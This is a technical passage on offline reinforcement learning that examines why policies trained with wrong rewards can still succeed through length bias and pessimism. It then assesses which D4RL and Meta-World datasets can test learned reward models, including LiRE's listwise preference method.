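The general version of the argument says that a pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem that nobody wrote into it. Let r̃ be the reward in the dataset, right or wrong. The problem is to

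maximise the expected return under r̃, subject to never taking an action in a state where the dataset has no example of it.

Li and colleagues formalize the constraint with a cost of 1 for each state-action pair outside the data and 0 for each pair inside. The expected discounted sum of these costs must be zero.

An ordinary algorithm solves this problem without being given the constraint because a dataset fixes the reward only for the pairs it contains. Many complete reward functions agree with the dataset on those pairs and differ elsewhere. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm finds a policy that, under each of these functions, does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. Li and colleagues call this property *admissibility*. One of the functions keeps the recorded rewards and adds a large penalty for every step outside the data. If the penalty is 100 and a policy could gain at most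 10 by leaving the data, a policy that leaves in one run out of five loses 20 on average, which is more than it could gain. The algorithm's policy must therefore rarely leave the data to do well under this function.

Survival alone doesn't make a policy good at the task. For that, the policies that stay within the data must also earn a high true return, which is the property called positive data bias. The formal definition considers every reward in a chosen class and every policy that comes within a margin δ of solving the constrained problem for that reward. Let J be the expected true return and π* the best policy. The dataset has a positive bias of 1/ε if all these policies satisfy

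J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε + O(δ),

where O(δ) is an allowance that shrinks in proportion to δ. A small ε means that even the worst reward in the class does little harm. If ε is zero, the bias is infinite.

The main theorem combines the two parts. With high probability, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι),

and its chance of leaving the recorded states, averaged over time with discounting, is at most ι. The quantity ι becomes small as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow. The informal statement in the body of the paper leaves out ε, but this term matters because neither more data nor more pessimism reduces it. The theorem needs several assumptions:

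1. The data cover the actions of the best policy, in the sense of the finite ratio described earlier.
2. The rewards in the dataset lie between −1 and 1 and belong to a class for which the data have a positive bias.
3. The data also cover the policy that solves the constrained problem, and a policy that violates the constraint slightly can gain only slightly more return.
4. The algorithm is pessimistic enough. It must guard against unrecorded rewards as low as −(K/δ + 2), where K limits how much a policy can gain by breaking the constraint.

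The last condition can be hard to meet. With K = 1 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm must allow for rewards of −102 outside the data, although no recorded reward is below −1.

Li and colleagues conclude that offline RL is *doubly robust*, meaning that it can find a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. Earlier theory gave guarantees only when the reward in the data was the true one.

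### Where the bias comes from

Expert recordings are one source of this bias. If the best policy produced all the recordings, a learner can stay within the data only by following that policy, and the bias is infinite for any bounded reward. This confirms Shin and colleagues' conjecture about expert datasets. If the expert is only close to the best, the proof also requires the expert to always take the same action in the same state. If an expert turns the wrong way once in a hundred visits to a state, the data include that turn. A cloned policy would make the wrong turn about as rarely as the expert, but a learner with a reversed reward could make it every time without leaving the data.

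The second source is *length bias*, which does not need an expert. A dataset has this bias if longer recordings come closer to the best possible return. Li, Misra and colleagues trace it to ordinary ways of collecting data on their paper's web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*. People stop and reset a robot that is making no progress, to save time, and they intervene before it does damage. Recordings of bad behaviour are therefore short, so a policy that tries to stay within the data has to avoid that behaviour.

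In hopper-medium, where a fall ends the episode, the score is almost proportional to the episode's length. The policy that collected the recordings did fall, but if each recording stops just before the fall, the data contain only upright robots, so a learner that keeps to states in the data stays upright. This is why Li and colleagues deleted the final steps in their wrong-reward experiments. If the recordings included the falls, the learner could fall and still be within the data.

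Tasks with a goal seem to work the other way round, because success makes an episode shorter. In their Meta-World experiments, Li and colleagues marked success as an end state that lasts forever, so a successful recording counts as having unlimited length. Failed recordings stop after 500 steps, and what would have followed is unknown. In the original version, every recording lasts 500 steps whether or not the robot succeeds, and Li and colleagues say that such data do not generally have a positive bias. Changing how episodes end can therefore create the bias even if the robot and the goal stay the same.

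### Why diverse data weaken the effect

More varied recordings give a policy more ways to stay within the data, some of which may earn little true reward. On the medium-replay datasets for hopper and walker2d, which mix recordings from many versions of a learning agent, Li and colleagues found that policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true one. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and between 41 and 46 with the three wrong ones. All episodes in that dataset last 1,000 steps, but their scores range from 0 to nearly 100, so survival is a poor indicator of quality.

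This conflicts with the usual advice to collect data that are as exploratory as possible. Wider coverage can improve the best policy a learner could find with the true reward, but it also means that training on a wrong reward can produce a worse policy. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that, without a good reward, a diverse dataset can reduce performance.

Shin and colleagues also recommend random or multi-task data for testing rewards, but random actions alone are not enough. Hopper-random has a strong length bias because the robot falls at different times, and ATAC scored higher on it with each of the three wrong rewards than with the true one. The maze recordings avoid this problem because they form one continuous trajectory. A policy can also stay within the recorded data without heading for the goal used in testing.

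For the reward to matter, a dataset needs recordings that differ in quality for reasons other than their length. Halfcheetah-medium has no length bias, but its recordings are all of similar quality, so a policy trained on a wrong reward still does about as well as the recordings. With AWR, training on the true reward adds little.

### What the theorem leaves open

Li and colleagues discuss admissibility for nine algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI. They give full proofs for most of them and only a sketch for MOPO. The nine do not include AWR, CQL or IQL, so the theorem does not directly explain most of the OPRL results, which used AWR. The arguments about copying and episode length do apply to AWR.

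Results with other algorithms were mixed. IQL has no explicit pessimism but sometimes did well with wrong rewards, while CQL failed almost completely with them on most walker2d datasets. The decision transformer, which predicts actions from a requested return, was mostly insensitive to the reward. It has no pessimism setting, and Li and colleagues suggest that its insensitivity on Meta-World may be because it does not explicitly maximise returns. Reward insensitivity therefore does not prove that an algorithm has a survival instinct.

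The theorem is also of limited use for partly correct rewards, which are what preference learning usually produces. If the data are positively biased for all bounded rewards, the theorem applies to a learned reward too. Otherwise, it does not show how accurate the reward model must be, and Li and colleagues leave learned rewards to future work. Their analysis also does not account for the difficulty of finding a good policy in practice, and their experiments did not include image-based datasets or algorithms that learn a model of the environment.

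A dataset can also be biased against what the user wants. Suppose an operator stopped the recording whenever the ball entered the left-hand corridor of a maze, and a user now prefers that route. The labels may correctly favour the first few steps into the corridor, but a pessimistic learner will avoid the corridor because the recordings stop there. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may fail to produce the right behaviour in such cases. They also warn that new reward labels may not easily correct social biases in recorded decisions. These failures are consistent with double robustness, because the theorem assumes that the data cover the best policy.

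### Designing data that depend on the reward

A positive bias in the data is helpful in practice. An operator who records only safe behaviour and stops early when something goes wrong may get a good policy even from a poor reward. On a benchmark, the same bias hides the difference between good and poor reward models, because the policy can learn much of the good behaviour from the data even when the reward is poor.

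A designer who wants to test rewards should therefore keep recording after a failure and make every episode the same length. Shin and colleagues did this with CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. Episodes normally end when the pole tips too far, but in their version the pole could swing below the track and every episode lasted 200 steps. The dataset should also contain several behaviours that last the whole episode but have very different true returns, so that the policy learner needs the reward to choose between them.

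## Choosing among the D4RL datasets

Fu and colleagues built D4RL to test offline RL with a known reward, so anyone testing learned rewards must check its datasets one by one. Two published experiments have done much of this checking. Shin and colleagues screened 17 datasets: two mazes, two traffic simulations, five datasets each for HalfCheetah and Hopper, and three for a robot arm in a kitchen. They trained AWR with the true reward, a constant reward and a zero reward, and averaged three runs of each. They kept the five datasets with a listed degradation of 20 per cent or more: maze2d-umaze, maze2d-medium, flow-merge-random, halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete. Their appendix repeats the screen with BCQ, BEAR and CQL, but they selected the datasets using the AWR results.

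Li and colleagues covered 15 locomotion datasets, five each for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They trained five policy learners (ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the decision transformer) on the true reward and the three wrong ones. Each score averages ten runs, with 50 test episodes per run. CQL is the only learner in both papers.

The table below shows degradation percentages for all four of Shin and colleagues' learners, all calculated with the main-text formula so that they are comparable. It omits the kitchen datasets because their scores have too few digits for the calculation.

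| Degradation, per cent | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87 | 81 | 32 | 75 |
| maze2d-medium | 86 | 74 | 0 | 71 |
| flow-merge-random | 58 | 94 | 0 | 37 |
| flow-ring-random | 0 | 31 | 0 | 20 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 5 | 6 | 14 | 73 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 3 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
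| halfcheetah-expert | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| hopper-random | 0 | 0 | 3 | 48 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 0 | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| hopper-medium | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 1 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| hopper-expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the smallest maze passes with all four learners. Shin and colleagues would have kept one dataset if they had used BEAR to choose, and eight if they had used CQL.

### Maze2D

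The case is strongest for using the maze datasets. In the medium maze, AWR, BCQ and CQL scored 134.6, 106.6 and 107.9 with the true reward, while no uninformative alternative reward led to a score above 44.8. But BEAR failed there even with the true reward.

These results apply to the version of the maze with a dense reward, which rises as the ball approaches the goal. In a table of results from human labellers, Shin and colleagues call the dataset "maze2d-medium-dense-v1" and give the same true-reward score of 134.6. In D4RL, the plain name "maze2d-medium" refers to a version with a reward only at the goal. The earlier baseline scores, in which behaviour cloning beat both CQL and AWR, come from that version. That version is a poor choice for testing learned rewards because CQL and AWR do badly on it even with the correct reward. Anyone who downloads the data should check which version they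 have.

The smallest maze has a narrower useful range of scores than you would expect from its percentage. A ball that wanders around a small maze is often near the goal, so AWR scored about 55 even with zero rewards, compared with 104 with the true reward. A reward-learning method that scores 60 there has learned almost nothing. The medium maze has a larger gap between the scores from a useless reward and a correct one. Neither group screened D4RL's large maze.

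### Flow

The Flow datasets come from traffic simulations. In flow-merge, the agent directs vehicles where two streams of traffic join on a highway, and its reward depends on how well the traffic flows. AWR earned 160.3 with the true reward and about 85 when that reward was replaced with a constant or zeros. The random policy earned 117.0, so AWR with the true reward beat the best alternative by only 43 points.

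Three runs may be too few to measure this lead reliably. With zero rewards, AWR is behaviour cloning, and a random policy produced the recordings, so the clone should score about as well as the random policy. It scored 31 points lower. The gap might be noise, or a cloned policy might average out random actions in a way that slows the traffic. The BCQ results are stronger evidence that the reward matters, with a score of 334 for the true reward and 130.3 for the best alternative. CQL also did better with the true reward, but by only 39 points. BEAR scored 75.9 with the true reward, which is worse than acting at random. Flow-merge-random is a reasonable choice with BCQ, but it needs more runs with AWR or CQL.

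Flow-ring-random, which puts the cars on a circular road, is harder to judge. AWR earned −42.5 with the true reward and −42.9 with a constant reward, so Shin and colleagues rejected the dataset. But BCQ and CQL reached about 14 with the true reward and did much worse without it, which suggests that AWR failed to use the reward. However, BEAR earned 18.2 with a constant reward, the highest score any learner achieved on this dataset with any reward, so the dataset is a poor test of reward learning, at least until someone repeats the experiment.

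### Kitchen

In the kitchen tasks, a robot arm with nine joints has to complete four subtasks in sequence (*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, 2024). According to *AdamO* (2026), the three datasets, called complete, partial and mixed, differ in how directly the recordings match the tested task and how much stitching the learner has to do.

Shin and colleagues kept kitchen-complete on very little evidence. AWR scored 0.3 on it with the true reward, 0.2 with the constant reward and 0.3 with zeros. Its published degradation is 25.0 per cent, yet kitchen-partial has the same three scores and a degradation of 0.0. Rounding could explain the difference, since scores of 0.34 with the true reward and 0.255 with zeros would both round to 0.3 and give a degradation of 25 per cent. If so, kitchen-complete passed because of a difference of less than 0.1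 between averages of three runs.

For kitchen-mixed, the table lists a score of 0.3 with the true reward, 0.5 with the constant reward and a degradation of 16.7 per cent. The formula gives zero whenever an uninformative reward beats the true one, so rounding cannot explain the discrepancy, and either a score or the percentage must be wrong.

The other learners' results do not support the selection either. On kitchen-complete, BEAR and CQL both scored 0.8 with the true reward and 0.7 with the constant reward, and BCQ did better with the constant reward. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the selection, since the recordings in kitchen-complete show the tested task from start to finish, and Shin and colleagues themselves argue that copying is enough when all the data come from an expert. On kitchen-mixed, CQL scored 0.8 with zero rewards and 0.6 with the true reward, although that dataset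 looks more promising because its recordings need more stitching.

This weakens any comparison of methods on kitchen-complete. Rewards learned from preferences scored between 48.5 and 158.8 on that dataset, where the true reward scores 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that some of the learned rewards may have helped the policy learner more than the true reward does, but differences this large could also come from dividing one small, noisy score by another. None of the three kitchen datasets has passed a convincing screen.

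### HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah has the most evidence, because both groups tested all five of its datasets. Its episodes also have a fixed length, so their length reveals nothing about the reward. The next table shows D4RL scores from Li and colleagues. Each pair gives the score with the true reward, followed by the better of the two scores obtained by replacing the reward with zeros or random numbers.

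| HalfCheetah dataset | Behaviour cloning | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1.9 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 2.6 / 2.3 | 18.6 / 2.0 | 30.7 / 1.0 | 2.3 / 2.3 |
| medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 / 33.7 | 48.5 / 36.1 | 43.7 / 36.1 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 38.6 / 37.2 |
| medium | 42.2 | 51.2 / 43.1 | 49.4 / 43.0 | 50.0 / 42.3 | 57.2 / 43.5 | 43.0 / 43.0 |
| medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 / 46.4 | 86.7 / 52.6 | 94.8 / 70.8 | 75.2 / 81.2 | 78.8 / 81.1 |
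| expert | 92.9 | 94.0 / 92.4 | 94.6 / 92.9 | 96.8 / 92.9 | 92.3 / 93.9 | 92.6 / 92.8 |

**Halfcheetah-random** sits exactly at the 20 per cent degradation threshold with AWR, but the more serious problem is that neither policy AWR learned ran in any useful sense. The true reward is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so a robot that stands still earns 0. AWR earned −48.3 when trained with zero rewards and 11.0 when trained with the true reward, a difference of half a point out of 100 on the D4RL scale. A return of 11 over 1,000 steps is 0.011 per step, compared with about 12 per step for D4RL's expert. The degradation reached 20 per cent only because the gap is measured as a share of the range between the random policy, which earns −285.8, and AWR with the true reward, and that range is only about 297.

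CQL and IQL did better with the true reward than with the alternatives, but BCQ, BEAR, ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer did not. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, CQL scored 3,140.7 with the true reward and below zero with every alternative. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with CQL and a smaller gap with IQL. The dataset is therefore a good test of rewards with CQL but a very poor one with AWR, the learner for which Shin and colleagues selected it.

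**Halfcheetah-medium-replay.** In Shin and colleagues' screen, AWR loses only 5 per cent on this dataset, while CQL loses 73 per cent (79.6 in the appendix, by the other formula). Li and colleagues found a much smaller loss with CQL, whose score fell 29 per cent, from 48.2 to 34.2.

Tuning probably accounts for much of this disagreement. CQL's α setting controls how strongly it lowers the values of unrecorded actions. Li and colleagues tuned α separately for each reward, choosing 0.1 for the true reward and 100 for each of the wrong ones. At 100, CQL ended up close to behaviour cloning. Shin and colleagues used settings that CQL's author had suggested, and with zero rewards their policy returned −512.2, worse than acting at random. Much of the 73 per cent may therefore be due to CQL's poor performance under unsuitable settings.

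The degradation also depends on the design of the network. Li and colleagues repeated their CQL experiments with three hidden layers instead of two and a slightly different form of policy. The scores on this dataset became 47.8 with the true reward and 38.3 with zeros, so the degradation fell from 29 per cent to just under 20, which was enough to cross the threshold.

ATAC and PSPI also lose more than 20 per cent on this dataset, and IQL loses 17 per cent. AWR, BCQ, BEAR and the decision transformer lose less. ATAC also scored higher with the reversed reward (40.3) than with a zero reward (33.7). A benchmark that ranks a reversed reward above a zero reward may also misrank learned rewards.

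**Halfcheetah-medium.** The gaps here are smaller in percentage terms but very consistent. ATAC scored 51.2 with the true reward and 43.1 with zeros, each with a standard error of only 0.1, so a perfect reward would be easy to tell from a useless one. Comparing two fairly good reward models would be harder, because their scores would have to fall within a range of about eight points and training the models would add variation. The dataset may serve as a secondary test with ATAC, PSPI, IQL or CQL. It is useless with the decision transformer, which scored 43.0 with every reward.

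**Halfcheetah-medium-expert.** The true reward clearly helped ATAC, PSPI and IQL, but the gap between their scores with true and wrong rewards overstates their advantage, because behaviour cloning scored 67.9 with no reward. With the true reward, ATAC scored about 24 points more than behaviour cloning and 45 points more than it did with the better of the two uninformative rewards.

CQL scored higher with zero rewards than with the true reward in both papers. In Shin and colleagues' experiment, it scored 5,505.3 with zeros and 3,544.6 with the true reward. In Li and colleagues' experiment, reversing the reward reduced the score to 42.4, so CQL does respond to rewards on this dataset. But a reward model that always returned zero would still beat a perfect one. AWR scored only 669.9 with the true reward, so its 11 per cent degradation is weak evidence about the data.

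**Halfcheetah-expert.** Shin and colleagues were right that expert-only datasets need no reward, but most of their HalfCheetah results cannot support the claim, because AWR, BCQ and CQL evidently failed to train. With every reward set to zero, AWR should have matched a cloned expert, but it earned a return of 493.1. Li and colleagues' cloned policy earned about 11,250 (92.9 on the D4RL scale). AWR also did badly with the true reward, as did BCQ and CQL, which earned 63.6 and 258.2.

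Only BEAR learned the task in that experiment, and it did almost as well with a constant reward as with the true one. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence, since all five of their learners scored between 88 and 94 with each of the three wrong rewards. This dataset is therefore unsuitable for comparing reward models.

### Hopper and Walker2d

Shin and colleagues left the falls in the Hopper recordings, so episode length could still reveal part of the task. In this setup, AWR did better with a constant reward than with the true one on four of the five Hopper datasets. On the fifth, hopper-medium-expert, it scored 615.8 with the constant reward and 623 with the true one. BEAR also did better with an uninformative reward than with the true one on four of the five.

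Some Hopper datasets pass with BCQ or CQL, but these results are weak. Hopper-medium-expert passes with BCQ at a degradation of 36 per cent, but BCQ earned only 343.3 there with the true reward, while BEAR earned 2,269.7 with the true reward and 2,995.2 with a constant one. Hopper-random passes with CQL at 48 per cent, but a benchmark should not depend on this result because Li and colleagues could not reproduce it. When they trained CQL on that dataset with the true reward, the robot fell after 48 steps on average and scored 3.0.

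Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards work well on datasets where longer recordings have higher returns. On hopper-medium, ATAC and PSPI scored between 88 and 94 with the three wrong rewards, and 84.8 and 94.5 with the true one. On walker2d-medium, ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer scored between 71 and 78 with wrong rewards, not far below the 77 to 88 they scored with the true one. On walker2d-expert, all five learners scored above 100 with every wrong reward, and ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer also did so on hopper-expert.

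IQL and CQL often scored much lower with wrong rewards, but the wrong-reward copies of the datasets also lacked the steps in which the robot falls. The lower scores therefore don't by themselves show that any of these datasets are suitable for IQL or CQL. On hopper-expert, for example, CQL fell from 101.2 with the true reward to 0.7 with zeros. Removing the falls was enough to cause the drop, because without them CQL scored only 0.6 even with the true reward.

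The same check changes how to read the medium-replay results, where wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one. The table shows the effect of the deleted steps separately from the effect of the reward.

| Dataset and reward | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay, true reward, all steps | 101.5 | 101.4 | 61.0 | 79.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay, true reward, falls deleted | 99.4 | 99.1 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
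| hopper-medium-replay, better of zeros and random numbers, falls deleted | 77.2 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 7.6 |
| walker2d-medium-replay, true reward, all steps | 85.7 | 84.9 | 57.7 | 74.1 |
| walker2d-medium-replay, true reward, falls deleted | 80.2 | 81.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| walker2d-medium-replay, better of zeros and random numbers, falls deleted | 67.2 | 69.9 | 15.5 | 0.5 |

The reward itself matters for ATAC and PSPI. With the falls deleted, replacing the true reward with an uninformative one lowers ATAC's score by 22 per cent on Hopper and 16 per cent on Walker2d, and PSPI's by 53 and 14 per cent. IQL and CQL fail without the falls whatever the reward is, so the comparison can't be used to judge how much the reward matters to them. The decision transformer, which does not use the signal that an episode has ended, dropped from 84.0 to 67.8 on Hopper, but on Walker2d it did better with random numbers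 as the reward than with the true reward.

Hopper-medium-replay is thus the most promising of these ten datasets, but only with PSPI or perhaps ATAC. Li and colleagues did not test a constant reward, however, and a real preference-learning experiment would probably leave the falls in the data, so a positive constant could favour long episodes. With AWR, a positive constant scored 1,127.4 on this dataset, compared with 1,045.6 for the true reward. Anyone who plans to use hopper-medium-replay should first train the chosen learner on a constant reward without removing any steps.

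Walker2d-random is also unsuitable. No learner scored above 7.2 on it with the true reward, so its scores can barely distinguish one reward from another.

### AntMaze and Adroit

AntMaze and Adroit are still common tests of offline RL, and *AdamO* uses both alongside the locomotion and kitchen tasks. Neither screening paper covers them, so for now one can judge them only by how their creators collected the data.

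AntMaze replaces the ball of Maze2D with a four-legged robot. In the basic version, antmaze-umaze, Fu and colleagues sent the robot from a fixed start to a specific goal. The recordings therefore show the robot following one route to that goal, and a policy might succeed by copying them if the test uses the same goal. Other versions are closer to Maze2D. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (2023) explains that the "play" datasets use hand-picked start and end points, the "diverse" datasets use random ones, and the recordings cover nearly the whole maze. Staying close to these recordings should not be enough to reach one particular goal.

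AntMaze still has two practical problems. Its reward changes only at the goal, so most pairs of segments would be ties. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also reports a bug in which the recordings assume a new random goal in each episode, while D4RL's simulator always uses the same one. When the researchers made the simulator choose random goals too, existing offline algorithms struggled to do anything useful, and the researchers left AntMaze out of their main results.

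The mismatch between recorded and tested goals need not be a defect in a test of reward learning. Maze2D has the same mismatch, which is part of why the reward matters there. But a reward recorded for one goal is wrong for another, so a designer who keeps the single test goal would have to recompute every reward from the robot's recorded position, preferably with a dense reward, and then run the full screen.

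Adroit looks less promising because a policy may do well on it largely by copying the data. Its tasks are to hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen and move a ball with a simulated hand. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* uses 25 human demonstrations for each task, plus recordings of a policy trained to copy them. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* describes such data as relatively narrow and closer to the tested task than the data in its other experiments.

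Copying the recorded behaviour may still work poorly, because Fu and colleagues list Adroit among the tasks where a learned policy may be unable to represent that behaviour exactly. If policies trained with the true reward and with zero reward both scored badly as a result, the dataset would be unsuitable for a different reason. Adroit's rewards are also sparse, which makes short segments hard for a program to label.

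### Which verdicts depend on the policy learner

Some datasets are good or bad choices for any learner that can do the task. Expert-only datasets do not test the reward, and hopper-medium and walker2d-medium are also poor choices. The two dense-reward mazes do test it, but only Shin and colleagues have screened them, with three runs each.

Whether halfcheetah-random, halfcheetah-medium-replay and halfcheetah-medium-expert are suitable depends on the policy learner, so a researcher should choose the learner before the dataset. With AWR, the mazes are the best choice and flow-merge-random is a possible addition. With CQL, one can add halfcheetah-random and halfcheetah-medium-replay. IQL separates true from uninformative rewards on halfcheetah-random and halfcheetah-medium-expert, but neither group tried it on the mazes.

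| Dataset | Verdict for testing learned rewards | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze and maze2d-medium, dense versions | Suitable with AWR, BCQ or CQL | Large gaps between true and uninformative rewards |
| flow-merge-random | Suitable with BCQ; needs more runs with AWR or CQL | The random policy does fairly well |
| flow-ring-random | Doubtful | The best score came from a constant reward |
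| halfcheetah-random | Suitable with CQL or IQL only | Other learners hardly move even with the true reward |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | Suitable with CQL, ATAC or PSPI, after careful tuning | Gap of 12 to 14 points; small with most other learners |
| halfcheetah-medium | Secondary test only | Consistent but narrow gap |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | Suitable with ATAC, PSPI or IQL; not with CQL | CQL does better with zeros than with the true reward |
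| hopper-medium-replay | Possible with PSPI or ATAC | Needs a test with a constant reward and the falls included |
| walker2d-medium-replay | Weak | Gap of 11 to 13 points with ATAC and PSPI; unclear with IQL and CQL |
| Hopper and Walker2d: random, medium and medium-expert | Unsuitable | Uninformative rewards do well, or the true reward does badly |
| Expert datasets for all three robots | Unsuitable | Copying is enough |
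| Kitchen: complete, partial and mixed | Unproven | Tiny differences and inconsistent published figures |
| AntMaze: play and diverse | Untested, worth screening | Broad data, but sparse rewards and a goal mismatch |
| Adroit | Untested, probably unsuitable | Narrow data from attempts at the tested task |

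## Choosing among newer datasets

Some researchers have replaced D4RL's locomotion data with recordings from Meta-World or the DeepMind Control Suite. A dataset's suitability depends on its recordings, so changing the simulator is not enough. For example, many policies trained with a wrong reward still do well on one group's recordings of Meta-World's simulated robot arm, but such policies fail on another group's recordings of the same arm.

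### The same robot arm with different recordings

Li and colleagues recorded 110 trajectories for each of 15 Meta-World tasks. A hand-written controller that can do the task produced 10 of them, and the same controller with random noise added to its actions produced the other 100. Li and colleagues tested the trained policies on 50 goals absent from the recordings.

With zero, random or reversed rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally succeeded about as often as behaviour cloning, and clearly more often on several tasks, including inserting a peg and pushing an object. IQL's success rate fell somewhat as the reward moved further from the true one, but on many tasks it stayed close to that of behaviour cloning. A method that had learned nothing from its labels could therefore look competent on much of this data.

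In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) collected new Meta-World recordings to avoid this problem. On their main dataset for box-close, a task in which the arm puts a lid on a box, IQL succeeded in 93.4 per cent of test episodes when trained with the true reward, but in fewer than 1 per cent when trained with zeros, random numbers or the reversed reward.

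Both groups used box-close and IQL, so neither the simulator nor the policy learner explains the contrast. The recordings came from different sources. Li and colleagues also gave successful episodes a lasting end state, which added to the bias in their recordings.

### Recordings that include failure

For their *medium-replay* datasets, Choi and colleagues trained agents online with the true reward and recorded everything the agents did. They trained three agents on each of eight tasks and aimed to stop when the success rate was near 50 per cent. They checked the rate only every 50,000 steps, so the final rate ranged from 32 per cent on sweep to 78 per cent on lever-pull. The recordings begin with an untrained agent's failures and continue through partly successful attempts, so a policy can stay close to the recorded behaviour and still fail the task.

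Their *medium-expert* datasets cover three tasks. For each one, they combined 600 trajectories of very different quality:

| Trajectories | Source |
|---|---|
| 50 | An expert policy on the tested task |
| 50 | An expert policy with the object and goal in other positions |
| 100 | An expert policy for a different task |
| 200 | A random policy |
| 200 | A policy that follows the expert half the time and acts randomly otherwise |

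Every policy's actions also include strong random noise. Only the first 50 trajectories come from an expert doing the task in its original arrangement, so copying the whole mixture is unlikely to work.

### The wrong-reward check

Choi and colleagues trained IQL on each dataset with the true reward and three wrong ones, with six runs for each. The table shows success rates in per cent. The "uninformative" column gives the higher of the rates for all-zero and random rewards.

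The last three columns show how IQL performed with rewards learned from 500 program-generated labels. "Standard" is an ordinary reward model trained on randomly chosen pairs. This implementation of OPRL selects pairs on which several reward models disagree. LiRE is Choi and colleagues' own method.

| Dataset | True reward | Uninformative | Standard | OPRL | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium-replay** | | | | | |
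| box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 51.5 |
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 12.1 | 67.2 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 79.1 |
| dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 50.2 | 54.3 | 79.1 |
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 | 94.1 | 99.4 |
| lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 95.7 |
| sweep | 98.3 | 0.4 | 79.8 | 94.1 | 77.5 |
| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 49.1 |
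| **Medium-expert** | | | | | |
| box-close | 65.0 | 3.7 | 15.3 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
| sweep | 85.3 | 5.0 | 42.7 | 30.0 | 59.5 |
| hammer | 65.0 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 50.2 |

All eleven datasets pass easily. The smallest relative loss is on sweep-into, where an uninformative reward lowers the success rate by 69 per cent. With the reversed reward, the success rate never exceeds 2.4 per cent.

These results apply only to IQL, and Choi and colleagues did not include behaviour cloning in the check. They also took IQL's settings from earlier experiments on locomotion tasks and did not tune them for each reward. Tuning might raise some of the wrong-reward scores, but only a large increase would change the conclusion.

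### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A dataset can pass the screen and still fail to distinguish between reward models. On drawer-open, the true reward beats the uninformative ones by 74 points, but a standard reward model already reaches 98.1 per cent with 500 labels, so a better model could gain less than two points. Two methods that train policies without a separate reward model scored 19.0 and 35.9, so the task can still identify some weak methods. It might also become useful for comparing reward models with far fewer labels.

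Other tasks are too hard for an ordinary reward model. On sweep-into, the standard model scored 24.8 per cent, and a reward of all zeros scored 24.7. On both button-press tasks, the standard model did slightly worse than the better of the uninformative rewards. Doubling the labels to 1,000 barely helped, with scores of 26.1 on sweep-into, 9.3 on button-press-topdown and 0.6 on the version with a wall. Two reward models at this level would both look useless on these tasks, even if one predicted the labels much better.

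On the version with a wall, IQL succeeded more often with LiRE's learned reward (79.1 per cent) than with the true reward (56.3 per cent). Choi and colleagues suggest that rewards learned from preferences may be more effective for training than the true reward. If so, a method can score highest on this task because its reward suits IQL, even if that reward is no closer to the true one. The true-reward score is then not an upper limit, so a score expressed as a percentage of it can exceed 100.

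Lever-pull separates the methods best at this number of labels. Uninformative rewards score almost nothing there, the standard model gets about halfway to the true reward's score, and LiRE comes close to it. Box-close is harder but leaves more room for improvement.

### How LiRE ranks segments

LiRE (Listwise Reward Estimation) gets more training pairs from each label by keeping a ranked list of segments. Suppose seven segments are in order from worst to best. The labeller first compares a new segment with the fourth. If the new one is better, the next comparison is with the sixth, and the last is with the fifth or seventh. Three labels fix the new segment's position relative to all seven others. If the labeller calls two segments equal, they share a place and the search stops. In the main experiments, LiRE starts a new list after every 100 labels. An average list had about nine places, and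 each label yielded about 11 training pairs. From 500 labels, LiRE therefore gets roughly 5,700 pairs involving about 240 segments, while independent comparisons would give 500 pairs involving 1,000 segments. The method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. It also requires collecting the labels for each list in sequence, because each answer determines the next comparison.

LiRE also changes the formula that turns segment totals into predictions. It keeps every step's score above zero and sets

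P(A preferred to B) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)).

With totals of 3 and 2, the predicted probability is 0.60, compared with 0.73 under the usual exponential formula. Adding 100 to both totals changes the prediction to 0.502, so the labels carry some information about the reward's zero point, which they do not under the exponential formula. Multiplying every score by the same number does not change the prediction.

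The effects of the list and the new formula vary by task. On box-close, the standard model scored 10.3 per cent; the list alone raised this to 22.7, the formula alone to 11.3, and the two together to 51.5. On sweep-into, the formula alone scored 49.7 per cent, and adding the list made little difference (49.1).

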